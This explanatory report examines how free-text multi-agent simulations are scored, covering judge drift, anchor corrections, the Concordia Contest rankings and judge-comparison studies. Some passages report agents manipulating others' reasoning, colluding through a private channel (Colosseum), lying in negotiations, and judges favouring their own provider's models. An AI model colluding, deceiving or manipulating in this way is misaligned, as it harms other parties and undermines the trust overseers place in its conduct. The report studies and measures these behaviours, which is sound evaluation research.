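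Sunkavalli's study offers some indirect evidence that a judge's standard varies with the setting. The judges' severity relative to human raters differed between the Brazilian essays and a set of American ones by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations. But the two sets also differed in language, scale, rubric and human raters, so this is only suggestive. No published experiment seems to have kept the agents' conduct fixed, changed only the scenario, and measured what a judge counts as "fair".

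Cooperation rates are especially sensitive to drift if researchers compute them with a cut-off. Suppose ten villagers score 4, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8, and a score of at least 7 counts as cooperative. The average is 6.2 and the cooperation rate is 40%. If a slightly more generous reading of "cooperative" turns the four 6s into 7s, the average rises only to 6.6, but the cooperation rate doubles to 80%.

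### Long transcripts and batches

To save money, researchers often have a judge score many items in one prompt. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether an item's verdict depends on the other items in the prompt. Five small models judged 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, and then again in new random batches. In two of the tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers, 11–22% of decisions changed. That was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than after trivial edits to the prompt, such as a reworded instruction. Larger models were steadier, changing 6–15% of their decisions. On an easy task, giving star ratings to reviews, only 2.9–3.9% of the small models' decisions changed.

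The neighbouring texts and the judge's own earlier verdicts both affected its decisions. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the earlier verdicts with those from another batch, 7–23% of decisions changed. Replacing the neighbouring texts changed 9–26%. Overall accuracy hardly changed because upward shifts on some items offset downward shifts on others, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

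If a judge rates all five villagers in one prompt, Dora's score may depend on whether the judge has just marked Tom down. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion also shifts with the other criteria it assesses in the same call. Adding a rating for honesty could therefore change the ratings for cooperativeness.

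It is less clear whether a judge's standard shifts within one long transcript. *E2SIM* (2026) simulated ten characters over 60 days and had GPT-4.1 rate all ten in a single call, based on 3,600 actions. In each of five such simulations, every character scored 0 for social rules. The characters may have broken no rules, or the judge may have missed small offences in so much text. Nobody seems to have measured whether a judge would rate the same broken promise differently on day 50 than on day 2.

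### Noise or drift?

Researchers can measure random disagreement by having the same judge score the same transcripts again, with the same rubric and batches. Random differences tend to cancel out when researchers average many scores, but drift does not. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made a judge's average more stable but no closer to the human scores.

Separating drift from noise requires scoring twice with the same version, because the same amount of change can be mostly noise for one judge and mostly drift for another. Zhang and Yang compared the proposals each judge put in its top 30%. The move from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 changed 37% of that group, and the move from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 changed 39%. But scoring twice with the same version also changed the group, and the new version added only 12 percentage points to that change for Qwen, compared with 35 for Gemma.

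### Subtracting the drift

An *anchor set* is a fixed collection of transcripts with known scores, which a judge rescores at intervals. Li points out that because the transcripts don't change, a shift in the anchor scores can come from the judge but not from the agents.

Suppose the research group included an anchor set in both rounds.

| | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New transcripts | 6.2 | 7.1 | +0.9 |
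| Anchor set | 6.0 | 6.8 | +0.8 |

If the shift is *additive*, meaning that the June judge adds the same amount to every transcript, then drift accounts for 0.8 points of the rise. The estimated change in behaviour is

(7.1 − 6.2) − (6.8 − 6.0) = 0.1.

Even this small remainder may be noise. Suppose there are 25 anchor transcripts, and the changes in their individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average change then has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 points, so the drift could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.2 points. The villagers' behaviour could have improved by as much as 0.5 points or worsened by as much as 0.3, and uncertainty in the new transcripts widens this range further.

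Sunkavalli tested this kind of correction on the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. With 100 human-scored anchor essays, it reduced the false decline from 133 points to 0.1 on average, though a single correction was typically off by about 7 points.

The calculation shows how much the judge's scores moved but not why. To find out, the group could score the anchors with the new model and the old rubric, then with the old model and the new rubric. The anchors need to cover the same scenarios as the new transcripts and go through the judge in the same way. If the judge scores anchors one at a time and new transcripts in batches of 25, the comparison will miss any drift caused by batching.

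### When subtraction fails

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) contains the judge's assessment of x on each criterion, w gives the weight of each criterion, b is a constant, and g converts the total into a score. For cooperativeness, the criteria might be keeping promises, doing useful work and being polite.

If only b changes, the transcripts keep their order and subtraction works well, at least away from the ends of the scale. If w changes so that politeness counts for more, polite villagers who stay in bed gain points and rude ones who work lose them. The average anchor score might not move, even though the judge now rewards different conduct. If g becomes nearly flat, almost everyone gets the same score and no correction can recover the differences. This happened when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1. The new version gave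 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a specific justification for each.

The shift can even go in opposite directions for good and bad items. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on weak proposals but more lenient by 0.43 on strong ones. The overall shift was 0.11 standard deviations towards strictness, which doesn't reflect the change in either group.

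In the flood-wall example, suppose the June judge adds 1.4 points to transcripts of uncooperative villagers and 0.2 to those of cooperative ones. If the anchors are split evenly between the two kinds, their average rises by 0.8, as in the table. But if 80% of the new June transcripts show cooperative villagers, the judge has added only 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.44 points to their average. The real improvement is 0.46 points, more than four times the estimate of 0.1.

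Poorly chosen anchors can overstate or understate a shift. In Zhang and Yang's tests, Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on the wider pool of proposals, while the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the wider pool. Li adds that people's standards may also change. If the group now thinks lending a cart deserves full marks, old human scores are no longer a good reference, even for a judge that hasn't changed.

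Simulation researchers can keep every transcript, so it is often simpler to have the June judge rescore all the March episodes and compare those scores directly with the June episodes' scores. This takes more scoring than using a few anchors, but it doesn't require the shift to be additive. It still doesn't help if the June judge gives nearly everyone the same score.

### When the payoff rule changes

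Payoff rules change too. If the designer raises the deduction for working on the flood wall from 4 points to 5, a villager who works alongside two others gets 5 points instead of 6 for the same conduct. Fixing a bug, like those that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found in the negotiation benchmark, can have a similar effect. But anyone with both versions of the code can read what changed and run the old rule on the June actions to find out exactly how much of the difference in scores comes from the revision.

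If a judge runs on a company's servers, researchers may be unable to rerun the old version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider classed it as a legacy model. Researchers can store a judge whose weights are public and run it again later, but they can't learn which conduct the newer version rewards more by comparing the two sets of weights. A payoff rule offers less protection if a language model does the action mapping. After an update, that model could classify "I'll help if Tom turns up" as "work" instead of "stay home", which would change the scores without any edit to the payoff formula.

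## How was the 2024 Concordia Contest scored, and how firm is its ranking?

In late 2024, the organisers of the Concordia Contest, which was part of NeurIPS, ranked 25 entries by how well they cooperated in free-text simulations. Smith and colleagues published their full account of the contest at NeurIPS a year later. They describe the rankings in detail but do not say whether code or a language model produced the scores.

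### How the contest worked

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model now well out of date. The teams wrote only the *scaffolding*, the code that controls what the model remembers, which questions it answers before acting and which calculations it can use. The agent taehun_cgcal, for example, looked for common ground among the other agents while tracking its own expected profit. Another gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. Because all the teams used the same model, richer teams couldn't buy an advantage, but the ranking only compares ways of using one small model and can't show which models cooperate best.

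The table lists the five types of scenario. Its last column is inferred from their descriptions, and the contest's code may have counted other things.

| Scenario type | What the agents do | What a payoff rule could count |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then choose moves in small games such as the prisoner's dilemma | The moves |
| Pub Coordination | Agree with friends on a pub, although some pubs close unexpectedly | Who went where, and who preferred which pub |
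| Haggling | Bargain over fruit in groups of two to four merchants | Sales and prices |
| Labor Collective Action | Decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep working | Strikes and wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders | Contributions to defence, and perhaps kept agreements |

During development, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then ranked the final agents on 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen. Several participants reported much lower scores on these, which Smith and colleagues think may mean the agents were overfitted to the public scenarios.

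Scenarios ran in two modes. In *resident* mode, copies of the entry made up most of the population and background agents the rest, which tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a few uncooperative newcomers. In *visitor* mode, the entry was in the minority, which tested whether it could recognise and adopt other agents' customs. Two teams tried to exploit resident mode by having their agents recognise and cooperate with their own copies. These agents came 20th and 23rd out of 26 in the first ranking, which included a baseline agent called rational_agent.

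The top five entries then played against one another in a final. The final also included rational_agent, although it had come 16th, so Smith and colleagues sometimes count five finalists and sometimes six.

### Where did the scores come from?

In their formal protocol, Smith and colleagues score the focal agent by the proportion of agents who play jointly cooperative strategies. In their appendix, however, they describe a "language model-based reward model" in each environment that scored agents on the outcomes the game master generated, and they base the cooperation scores on agents' individual returns. This matches the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest*, in which the organisers told entrants that they would rank submissions by average returns.

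These methods can give different results. Suppose two sellers each have a fruit that cost them 2 coins, and one sells it for 3 coins and the other for 4.9. If a completed sale counts as joint cooperation, both sellers have the same proportion of joint cooperation, but their returns are 1 coin and 2.9 coins. A reward model might score either seller higher, depending on its instructions.

The descriptions may be less contradictory than they seem. Smith and colleagues call the protocol an ideal that the contest could only approximate, so the organisers may never have calculated the proportion of cooperative agents. "Reward model" could also mean a judge that scored the narrative directly, or a model that only did the action mapping for a payoff rule.

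Some details suggest that code was involved in the scoring. Every scenario had a theoretical minimum and maximum score, and some raw scores were minus infinity, which a program can return but a judge using a ten-point scale would not. Reality Show and Haggling could also be scored with simple payoff arithmetic. State Formation most likely needed a model's interpretation, more than the other scenarios, because agents had to satisfy several groups and follow through on agreements. But these details don't establish how any particular scenario was scored.

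The organisers released the scenarios and evaluation scripts as version 1.8.9 of Concordia. That code should show, for each type of scenario, whether a language model interpreted the events before the program assigned a score. Readers can't tell this from the published account alone, so the contest isn't clear evidence for or against either method.

### Does a high return mean cooperation?

If the scores were individual returns, they measured cooperation only indirectly. Smith and colleagues defend this measure by saying they chose scenarios in which they intended agents to do well only by finding mutual gains. This is plausible for the strike, because the boss raises wages only if enough workers join. It is less convincing for haggling, where a merchant who is sure of a sale can still earn more by getting a better price at the other side's expense.

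The organisers deliberately included some uncooperative populations, and they acknowledge that the test scenarios offered several ways to exploit irrational behaviour. One team took an openly adversarial approach, with an agent that repeated other agents' stated actions in altered form to manipulate their reasoning.

Resident mode reduces this problem if the score is an average over all copies of an entry. When two copies haggle with each other, the price doesn't change their average return, which improves only if they complete more worthwhile sales. In visitor mode, an entry can raise its score by exploiting the background agents.

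### What an average of 0.426 means

To compare scenarios, Smith and colleagues converted each raw score to a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (raw score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

The meaning of a score depends on the minimum and maximum the designer chooses. In the invented fruit sale, where the fruit cost the seller 2 coins and is worth 5 to the buyer, the seller's worst result might be −2 (giving the fruit away) and the best 3 (selling it for 5 coins). Walking away then scores 0.4, and selling for 3 coins scores 0.6. If the designer sets the minimum at 0, because a sensible seller can always walk away, the same outcomes score 0 and 0.33.

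The average agent in the contest scored 0.426. Smith and colleagues reasonably see a lot of room for improvement, but the score doesn't mean that agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation. On the first scale in the fruit example, 0.426 is barely better than no deal. It may also be impossible for everyone to reach the theoretical maximum at once, because the seller can earn 3 coins only if the buyer earns nothing.

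An earlier contest, Melting Pot, used a scale that is easier to interpret. AIcrowd told contestants that the worst baseline agent in each scenario scored 0 and the best scored 1. Entries could fall outside that range, and a score above 1 meant that an entry had beaten every baseline. But adding a stronger baseline lowers everyone's score.

The standard error of the contest average was only 0.005, but this doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. Agents averaged close to 0.9 in one scenario and less than 0.5 in most. With all scenarios weighted equally, adding another in which agents averaged 0.9 would have raised the contest average by about 0.03, six times the standard error.

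Smith and colleagues also replaced every score of minus infinity with the scenario's minimum. They don't explain what produced these scores, but failed runs are one possibility. If the minimum were 0, an agent with nine runs at 0.5 and one replaced score would average 0.45. If a software error caused the failure, the lower average would not reflect a lack of cooperation.

The choice of scale also complicates one of the main findings. Before the contest, the designers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Agents scored roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Smith and colleagues take this as evidence that the contest tests those skills. But the persuasion label applies to every scenario type except haggling, coordination only to the pubs,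 and following conventions only to the reality show. The apparent effect of a skill is therefore hard to separate from the effect of how each type of scenario was scored.

### How much is an 11-point lead worth?

Smith and colleagues based the main ranking on Elo ratings, which depend on wins and losses, because the randomised settings made raw scores hard to compare. Since entries mostly met background agents in the first phase, a "win" presumably means that one entry scored higher than another in the same scenario.

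A lead of d Elo points implies an expected win rate of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

After the first phase, in2ai_megamind led with 1588 points and fluffyagent_v16 was second with 1577. The 11-point lead implies that in2ai_megamind would win 51.6% of comparisons between the two. The organisers would need about 3,800 independent comparisons between them to distinguish that rate from an even match with 95% confidence. The lead over fifth place was 26 points, which implies an expected win rate of 53.7%. Only the gap between the top and the bottom was large, at 176 points, or an expected win rate of 73%.

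Elo ignores the size of a win, so beating a rival 0.51 to 0.50 counts as much as beating it 0.9 to 0.1. This probably made little difference overall, because the Elo ranking closely matched the ranking by average score.

The scores also don't clearly separate many entries from the baseline. In *Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's March 2025 write-up, the organisers reported that 15 submissions had beaten their best baseline. When Smith and colleagues analysed the scores statistically and accounted for differences between scenarios, only five agents were significantly better than the rational_agent baseline. The first ranking can distinguish strong entries from weak ones, but it gives little reason to prefer an entry to the one ranked next to it.

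### Same scores, different order

Smith and colleagues also ranked the first-phase results with three methods from voting theory. These methods treat the results as ballots, each listing the entries from highest to lowest score.

*Copeland's method* gives an entry one point for each rival it beats on most ballots and half a point for each tie. *Ranked Pairs* builds an order from these head-to-head victories, starting with the most decisive and skipping any that contradict those already used. *Iterative Maximal Lotteries* finds the entry, or random mixture of entries, that no rival beats on balance, ranks it first, then removes it and repeats with the rest.

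A fourth, experimental method, *Evaluation without Aggregation*, applies the lottery method to each run separately instead of first combining the runs of a scenario. The table shows the positions of the finalists and two other entries, with "=" marking ties.

| Entry | Elo | Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Without aggregation | Final, by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 |
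| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 | – |
| synthetic_tom | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6= | 2= | – |
| rational_agent | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 |

The first-phase leader did well under every ranking method, which is better evidence for its position than its 11-point Elo lead. The order below it is much less stable. In the first phase, super_agent fell from third to sixth under Copeland's method, and fluffyagent_v16 fell from second to fifth under the lottery method. Smith and colleagues' statement that the top three agents were consistently the strongest under all ranking methods is therefore true only of the final.

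The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, moved the most, from joint second under Copeland's method to 13th without aggregation. This may be because its results varied between runs. Suppose one agent scores 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 in three runs of a scenario, and another scores 0.4 each time. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4, but the second wins two of the three runs. Neither order is wrong, since a user who can run an agent many times might prefer the first agent, and one who gets a single attempt might prefer the second.

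The lottery method also suggests that super_agent, xaurish_v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal had no natural order among themselves, because it assigned second place to a mixture of all three. Such a mixture can arise when A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, a cycle that a list from best to worst cannot show.

The published Copeland and Ranked Pairs scores can't both be correct if they come from the same ballots. According to the Copeland scores, in2ai_megamind beat all 25 rivals head to head. That must put it alone in first place under Ranked Pairs, but the published Ranked Pairs scores show it tied with super_agent. This makes taehun_cgcal's eighth place under Ranked Pairs somewhat doubtful too.

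All five first-phase rankings use the same episodes and scores, so they differ only in how they combine the scores. These differences don't measure a judge's errors. If a language model produced the scores, any errors it made went into all five rankings.

### Different opponents in the final

In the final, taehun_cgcal came first with 1561 Elo points, and in2ai_megamind fell from first to last with 1433. The agents were unchanged, but finalists now met other strong entries as well as the organisers' agents. in2ai_megamind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, and perhaps its choices suited the organisers' agents better than its new rivals. Smith and colleagues don't test this explanation.

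Even which entry comes last depends on the ranking method. The lottery method, Copeland's method and Ranked Pairs all put in2ai_megamind fourth in the final, ahead of super_agent and rational_agent. If an entry narrowly beats two opponents and loses heavily to the other three, Copeland's method gives it two points, as many as if it had won those two matches easily, but the heavy losses lower its Elo rating.

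The top three places are firmer. All four methods used for the final ranked taehun_cgcal first, fluffyagent_v16 second and loss_aversion_agent third. The winner beat each of the other five head to head and also ranks first by a combined Elo rating over both phases. Smith and colleagues write that the winner was never among the top five in the first phase, but in their own results it placed fourth by Elo and by the lottery method, and joint second by Copeland's method.

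Second and third place were 5 Elo points apart in the final, which implies that second place would beat third 50.7% of the time. The ranking methods agree on which was ahead, but they all use the same limited set of games, so their agreement doesn't show that the order would hold in new games.

Some participants complained that the organisers had changed the "evaluation model" during the contest, which disrupted their performance baselines. The term could refer to the model that ran the agents or to one that scored them. Either change would make earlier scores hard to compare with later ones, and a team that relied on those scores might have kept the wrong version of its agent. Participants also found that Elo ratings sometimes didn't match their own sense of how cooperative the agents were.

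### Maeve's apples

Smith and colleagues also used a language model to analyse the agents' behaviour, separately from the ranking. One of the model's summaries is about Maeve Parsnipvale, a merchant selling bruised apples to a buyer called Linnea. Maeve says she "paid two coins a piece for them" and offers to sell them for one and a half, then later for one and a quarter. The summary praises her adaptability, patience and cooperative intent, and says the haggling ended in a "pragmatic agreement".

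If Maeve did pay 2 coins for each apple, she would lose half a coin per apple at her first price and three-quarters of a coin at the second. A profit-based payoff rule would score her lower than if she had walked away. The summary doesn't mention the loss.

But Maeve may be bluffing, since sellers sometimes exaggerate their costs to make a price look generous. If the apples cost her 1 coin each, selling them at 1.25 coins earns her 0.25 coins per apple. The praise is then reasonable, and a judge who believed her would score her too low. We can't tell from the dialogue alone whether she is bluffing, so a judge would also need the scenario's record of what she paid to assess her profit.

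The researchers had asked for a short description of negotiating style, including cooperativeness, adaptability and how quickly the agent made concessions, so the summary isn't a failed attempt at scoring. This summary and the favorable one of Ivy Mossheart's failed haggle were selected as examples, so they don't show how often summaries and payoffs disagree.

### Ratings of character

In another analysis, a language model rated agents from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency, with a short justification from the dialogue. Smith and colleagues used these ratings to help explain why some agents did better than others, not to determine the ranking. They report that the ratings correlated with higher returns, but they don't say how strongly or compare the ratings with human ones.

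The correlation could mean that fair and consistent agents earn more because others are willing to deal with them. The model may also have rated agents more favourably because the logs showed they had succeeded, much as GPT-4o did when Yadav and colleagues asked it to assess agents' reasoning. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the model rate only the part of each conversation before the outcome was known, then checking whether the ratings still predict returns.

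How informative the correlation is also depends on how the returns were produced. If code calculated them from prices and moves, the trait ratings predicted an independently measured outcome. If a language model scored the narratives, the ratings and returns could agree partly because both models gave higher scores to polite, well-written dialogue.

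## Do rankings change when the scorer changes?

A judge that is equally lenient towards every agent still ranks them correctly, except when scores tie at the top of the scale. The order can change if the judge is more lenient towards some agents than others.

Suppose agent A cooperates in 60 of 100 decisions and agent B in 50. The judge recognises 95% of both agents' cooperative decisions, but it also mistakes 10% of A's uncooperative decisions and 40% of B's for cooperative ones, perhaps because B makes persuasive excuses. The reported cooperation rate is then 61% for A (57 correct credits plus 4 mistaken ones) and 67.5% for B (47.5 plus 20), so B ranks first even though A cooperated more often.

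| Uncooperative decisions wrongly credited | Reported rate for A | Reported rate for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for both | 61% | 52.5% | A |
| 40% for both | 73% | 67.5% | A |
| 10% for A, 40% for B | 61% | 67.5% | B |

Running more episodes only makes the wrong result look more certain. B comes out ahead about 80% of the time with 100 decisions per agent, and more than 99% of the time with 1,000.

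Correcting the rates with human-labelled examples, as Lee and colleagues recommend, can also fail. If a researcher pooled the examples from both agents, the judge would seem to credit 24 of 90 uncooperative decisions, or about 27%. Applying that figure to both agents gives corrected rates of about 50% for A and 60% for B, which reverses their true order. The researcher needs separate error rates for A and B. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) makes the same point about comparing two versions of a product, where human-labelled samples from both can reveal unequal error.

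### How often does a new judge change the order?

A judge can be more lenient toward some agents than others because it shares their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on benchmark questions with known answers. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. In a simulation, a judge might accept an excuse it would have made itself, though nobody seems to have tested this.

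The best evidence on changing judges comes from ordinary chatbot answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 comparisons between answers from nine chatbots. A human user had already voted on each comparison. Of the 36 possible pairs of chatbots, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each ranked only 2 in a different order from the human voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each reversed 6, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15.

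Collecting more verdicts often didn't make a model match people's preferences reliably. People had a clear preference in 23 of the pairs that Han and Kim tested directly. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced the human choice in 22 of them, with only 25 verdicts per pair. Luna failed to do so in 16 of the 23, even with the largest samples available (up to 100 verdicts), and Opus failed in 8.

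All five judges read the same answers, so the differences between their rankings came from the judges. These results don't show that Haiku is a better judge than Opus, because the standard is which answers users preferred, and users can prefer a worse answer.

Other studies found much more stable rankings. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) is closer to a social simulation, with some models playing literary characters and others running the world around them. Judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI picked the same top six models for playing characters, in the same order except that one judge swapped two of them. Their top six for running the world were identical. This agreement makes one judge's quirks less of a concern, but if all three judges reward fluent prose, they can agree on a ranking that a payoff rule would not support.

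Judges can also differ in leniency without changing the order much. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a Gemini judge and a Qwen judge scored the same 2,070 runs. On one measure, scored from 0 to 1, Gemini averaged 0.60 and Qwen 0.43, but their scores correlated at 0.92. The average absolute difference between their scores equalled the difference between their averages, so Gemini almost never scored a run lower than Qwen did. This is close to the harmless case in which one judge is more lenient towards every run.

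Scoring errors are also less likely to change rankings when the judge answers a narrow question. In the tournament by Sadab and colleagues, the judge only extracted dollar amounts. Its errors in a random check of 60 turns all went in the same direction, but they added up to only an estimated $1.76 per game, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in outcomes. Errors that small are unlikely to reorder agents unless the agents' scores were already close.

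### The case of CrucibleBench

CrucibleBench (2026), a hobby project by a group of friends, found a large change in rankings in a simulated social setting. It puts a language model in a text adventure with 12 rooms and four computer-controlled characters, where written rules govern the world. The group tested 13 models from eight providers. Each model played 25 runs with the goal of winning a character's trust and 25 with the goal of identifying a character in disguise. The 650 runs lasted 50 turns each.

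Code computes most of the score, which has four components: goal pursuit, social adaptation, world grounding and strategic sophistication. Two of the four rely heavily on a small Gemini model that classifies the player's dialogue, for example by labeling whether a question probes for information relevant to the objective. When a second model classified the same dialogue, the two agreed about probing questions only 50.3% of the time, hardly better than chance (κ = 0.04). Agreement ranged from 21.7% to 84.8% depending on which model was playing.

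The group then removed the two components that depended most on the classifier. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to the same family as the classifier, fell from third to ninth.

The classifier may have favoured its relative, but the family link "isn't proof of bias", as Davisb135, one of the project's makers, writes in *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?* (A MUD is a multi-user text game.)

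Removing components changes what the score measures as well as who assigns it. If four components are unrelated and contribute equally, the total of all four has a correlation of about 0.71 with the total of any two, even with perfect measurement. CrucibleBench's components may be related or have unequal weights, but a correlation of 0.70 is not low enough to show that the classifier was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro may simply be better at the skills measured by the two removed components.

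The classifier also affected the game itself, because its labels helped determine how much the characters trusted or suspected the player, which could change their later responses. The two remaining components may therefore still reflect its labels. The group reran the scoring code on the stored labels and reproduced every score exactly, but this only confirms the arithmetic.

Disagreement between two classifiers doesn't show which one is right. One model's dialogue may be harder to classify than another's. The leading models' confidence intervals overlapped, so chance alone would probably change their order somewhat. One of the 13 models also had to be affected most, and if chance decided which, it would be a Google model at least one time in 13.

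Larger studies found that some judges, but not all, favour models from their own provider. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimated that a GPT-4 judge favoured its own provider's models on a chat benchmark. In Han and Kim's study, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own providers' chatbots more than human voters did, whereas Haiku was harder on its own provider's. GPT-6 Luna did not favour OpenAI's chatbots but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

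Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested whether judges favour models from their own family. Eight judges rated 13 models in negotiations without being told which model was which. The GPT and Gemini judges rated their own families' reputations about 1 point higher out of 100 than other judges did, and the Claude judge rated its own family about 1 point lower. When the researchers removed every rating that a judge gave its own family, no model moved more than two places. Family favouritism could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's six-place fall in CrucibleBench only if it were much stronger there than in these negotiations.

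### Payoffs and judgments from the same episodes

The cleanest test would score the same free-text episodes for the same thing, once with a fixed payoff rule and once with a language-model judge, then compare the rankings. No large study of this kind seems to exist. A few studies are similar, but in most the judge scores something other than the payoff.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) compared methods for improving a buyer agent, using a formula for the buyer's utility. A Gemma model also judged pairs of negotiations, but it was asked which was more favourable to the buyer, a question close to what the formula measures. The judge preferred the method that did best on the formula over one rival in 71% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the type of market, and over another in roughly 70% to 83%. So a judge asked a specific question about outcomes can agree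 with a payoff formula, at least when one method is clearly better. The result is weaker evidence about agents that are nearly level.

PieArena gives a broader comparison, with over 25,000 negotiations about job offers, a patent-style licence and the price of a repair job. A formula converts each final agreement into payoffs, and Zhu and colleagues rank the models by the share of the joint gain they win. A GPT-5.2 judge also rates each negotiator's suitability for repeat business, based on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. The table shows how seven of the 13 models rank on each measure when they negotiate without extra planning tools.

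| Model | Rank by payoff | Rank by judged reputation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 6 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 13 | 12 |

Across all 13 models, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.52. Some of the changes in rank mean little, because the payoff estimates for third to ninth place overlap. The change is clear for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which won a smaller share than Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash but had a better reputation than either. The confidence intervals don't overlap in any of these comparisons.

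The judge may still be right despite these reversals, since a negotiator can be pleasant to deal with and still get a poor price. After Zhu and colleagues accounted for which models were playing, the side with the better judged reputation tended to win slightly less of the joint gain, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in reputation (one standard deviation). The side judged to have lied more tended to win about 1.9 points more for a typical difference in judged lying.

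Honesty rankings depend even more on which model is the judge. In PieArena, GPT-5's lie counts correlated at 0.76 with human annotators' counts, while Claude Opus 4.5's correlated at 0.25. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) had three models rate sellers' honesty in the same 640 bargaining trials with the same rubric. GPT-5.2 found an outright lie in 3% of its judgments, compared with 13% for GLM 5.2 and 25% for Claude Fable 5. A ranking of sellers by outright lies would therefore rest on about eight times as many cases with Fable as with GPT-5.2.

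### Talk and action in Colosseum

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents said to one another with what their actions achieved. In the main experiment, agents discuss a list of software tasks and then each claim one. The group does best if agents take tasks that suit them and avoid duplicates. In some runs, two agents also have a private channel they could use to collude against the others.

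The payoff measure uses *regret*, the number of points an agent loses by not making its best choice, given what everyone else chose. *Coalition advantage* is the other agents' average regret minus the average regret of the two agents with the private channel. If the two lose 1 point each and the others lose 3 each, the coalition advantage is 2. Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the conversations and rates collusion from 0 to 5.

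Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models and found that adding a private channel, without any encouragement to collude, raised the judge's collusion score by an average of 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 points, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have given the pair no advantage. The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan.

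Changes in how collusively the models talked were not clearly correlated with changes in how collusively they acted. Across the 19 models, the correlation was −0.24, and it was −0.14 in a second version in which the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward. Neither differs reliably from zero. With so few models, a weak positive correlation is also possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

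Correcting the judge's leniency probably wouldn't make the two measures agree. Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge's ranking agreed with theirs fairly well on the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred (a Kendall correlation of 0.67). Agreement was weaker on two questions about manipulating other agents (0.37 and 0.42). But the judge scored only the conversations and the payoff measure used only the actions, so even a perfect judge's ranking could have differed from the payoff measure's.

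The difference matters most for a model that gains a large coalition advantage but says little that a judge would score as collusion. GPT-4.1 mini had shown a large coalition advantage in the first experiment, so Nakamura and colleagues ran it again with 50 random seeds instead of 10. The private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30), but its judged collusion by only 0.13 points on the five-point scale. Because they chose this model for its large effect, the true advantage across similar models is probably smaller. Still, the judge's scores alone would have given little reason to worry about this model.

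## How can the two methods be combined and checked?

Hybrid scoring uses a language model only to extract facts, since the model can follow free-text bargaining. Code then calculates the score from those facts, applying the formula the same way every time.

### From facts to a score

For the fruit sale, a designer could proceed like this:

1. List the facts that the payoff depends on: whether both sides agreed, whether the fruit changed hands, and the price.
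2. Have a model extract each fact together with a quotation that supports it, and allow the answer "not enough evidence".
3. Have code confirm that each quotation appears in the transcript and that the facts match the recorded state. After a sale at 3 coins, the seller should have one fruit fewer and 3 coins more.
4. Send any mismatch to a person. For the other episodes, compute p − 2 for the seller and 5 − p for the buyer.

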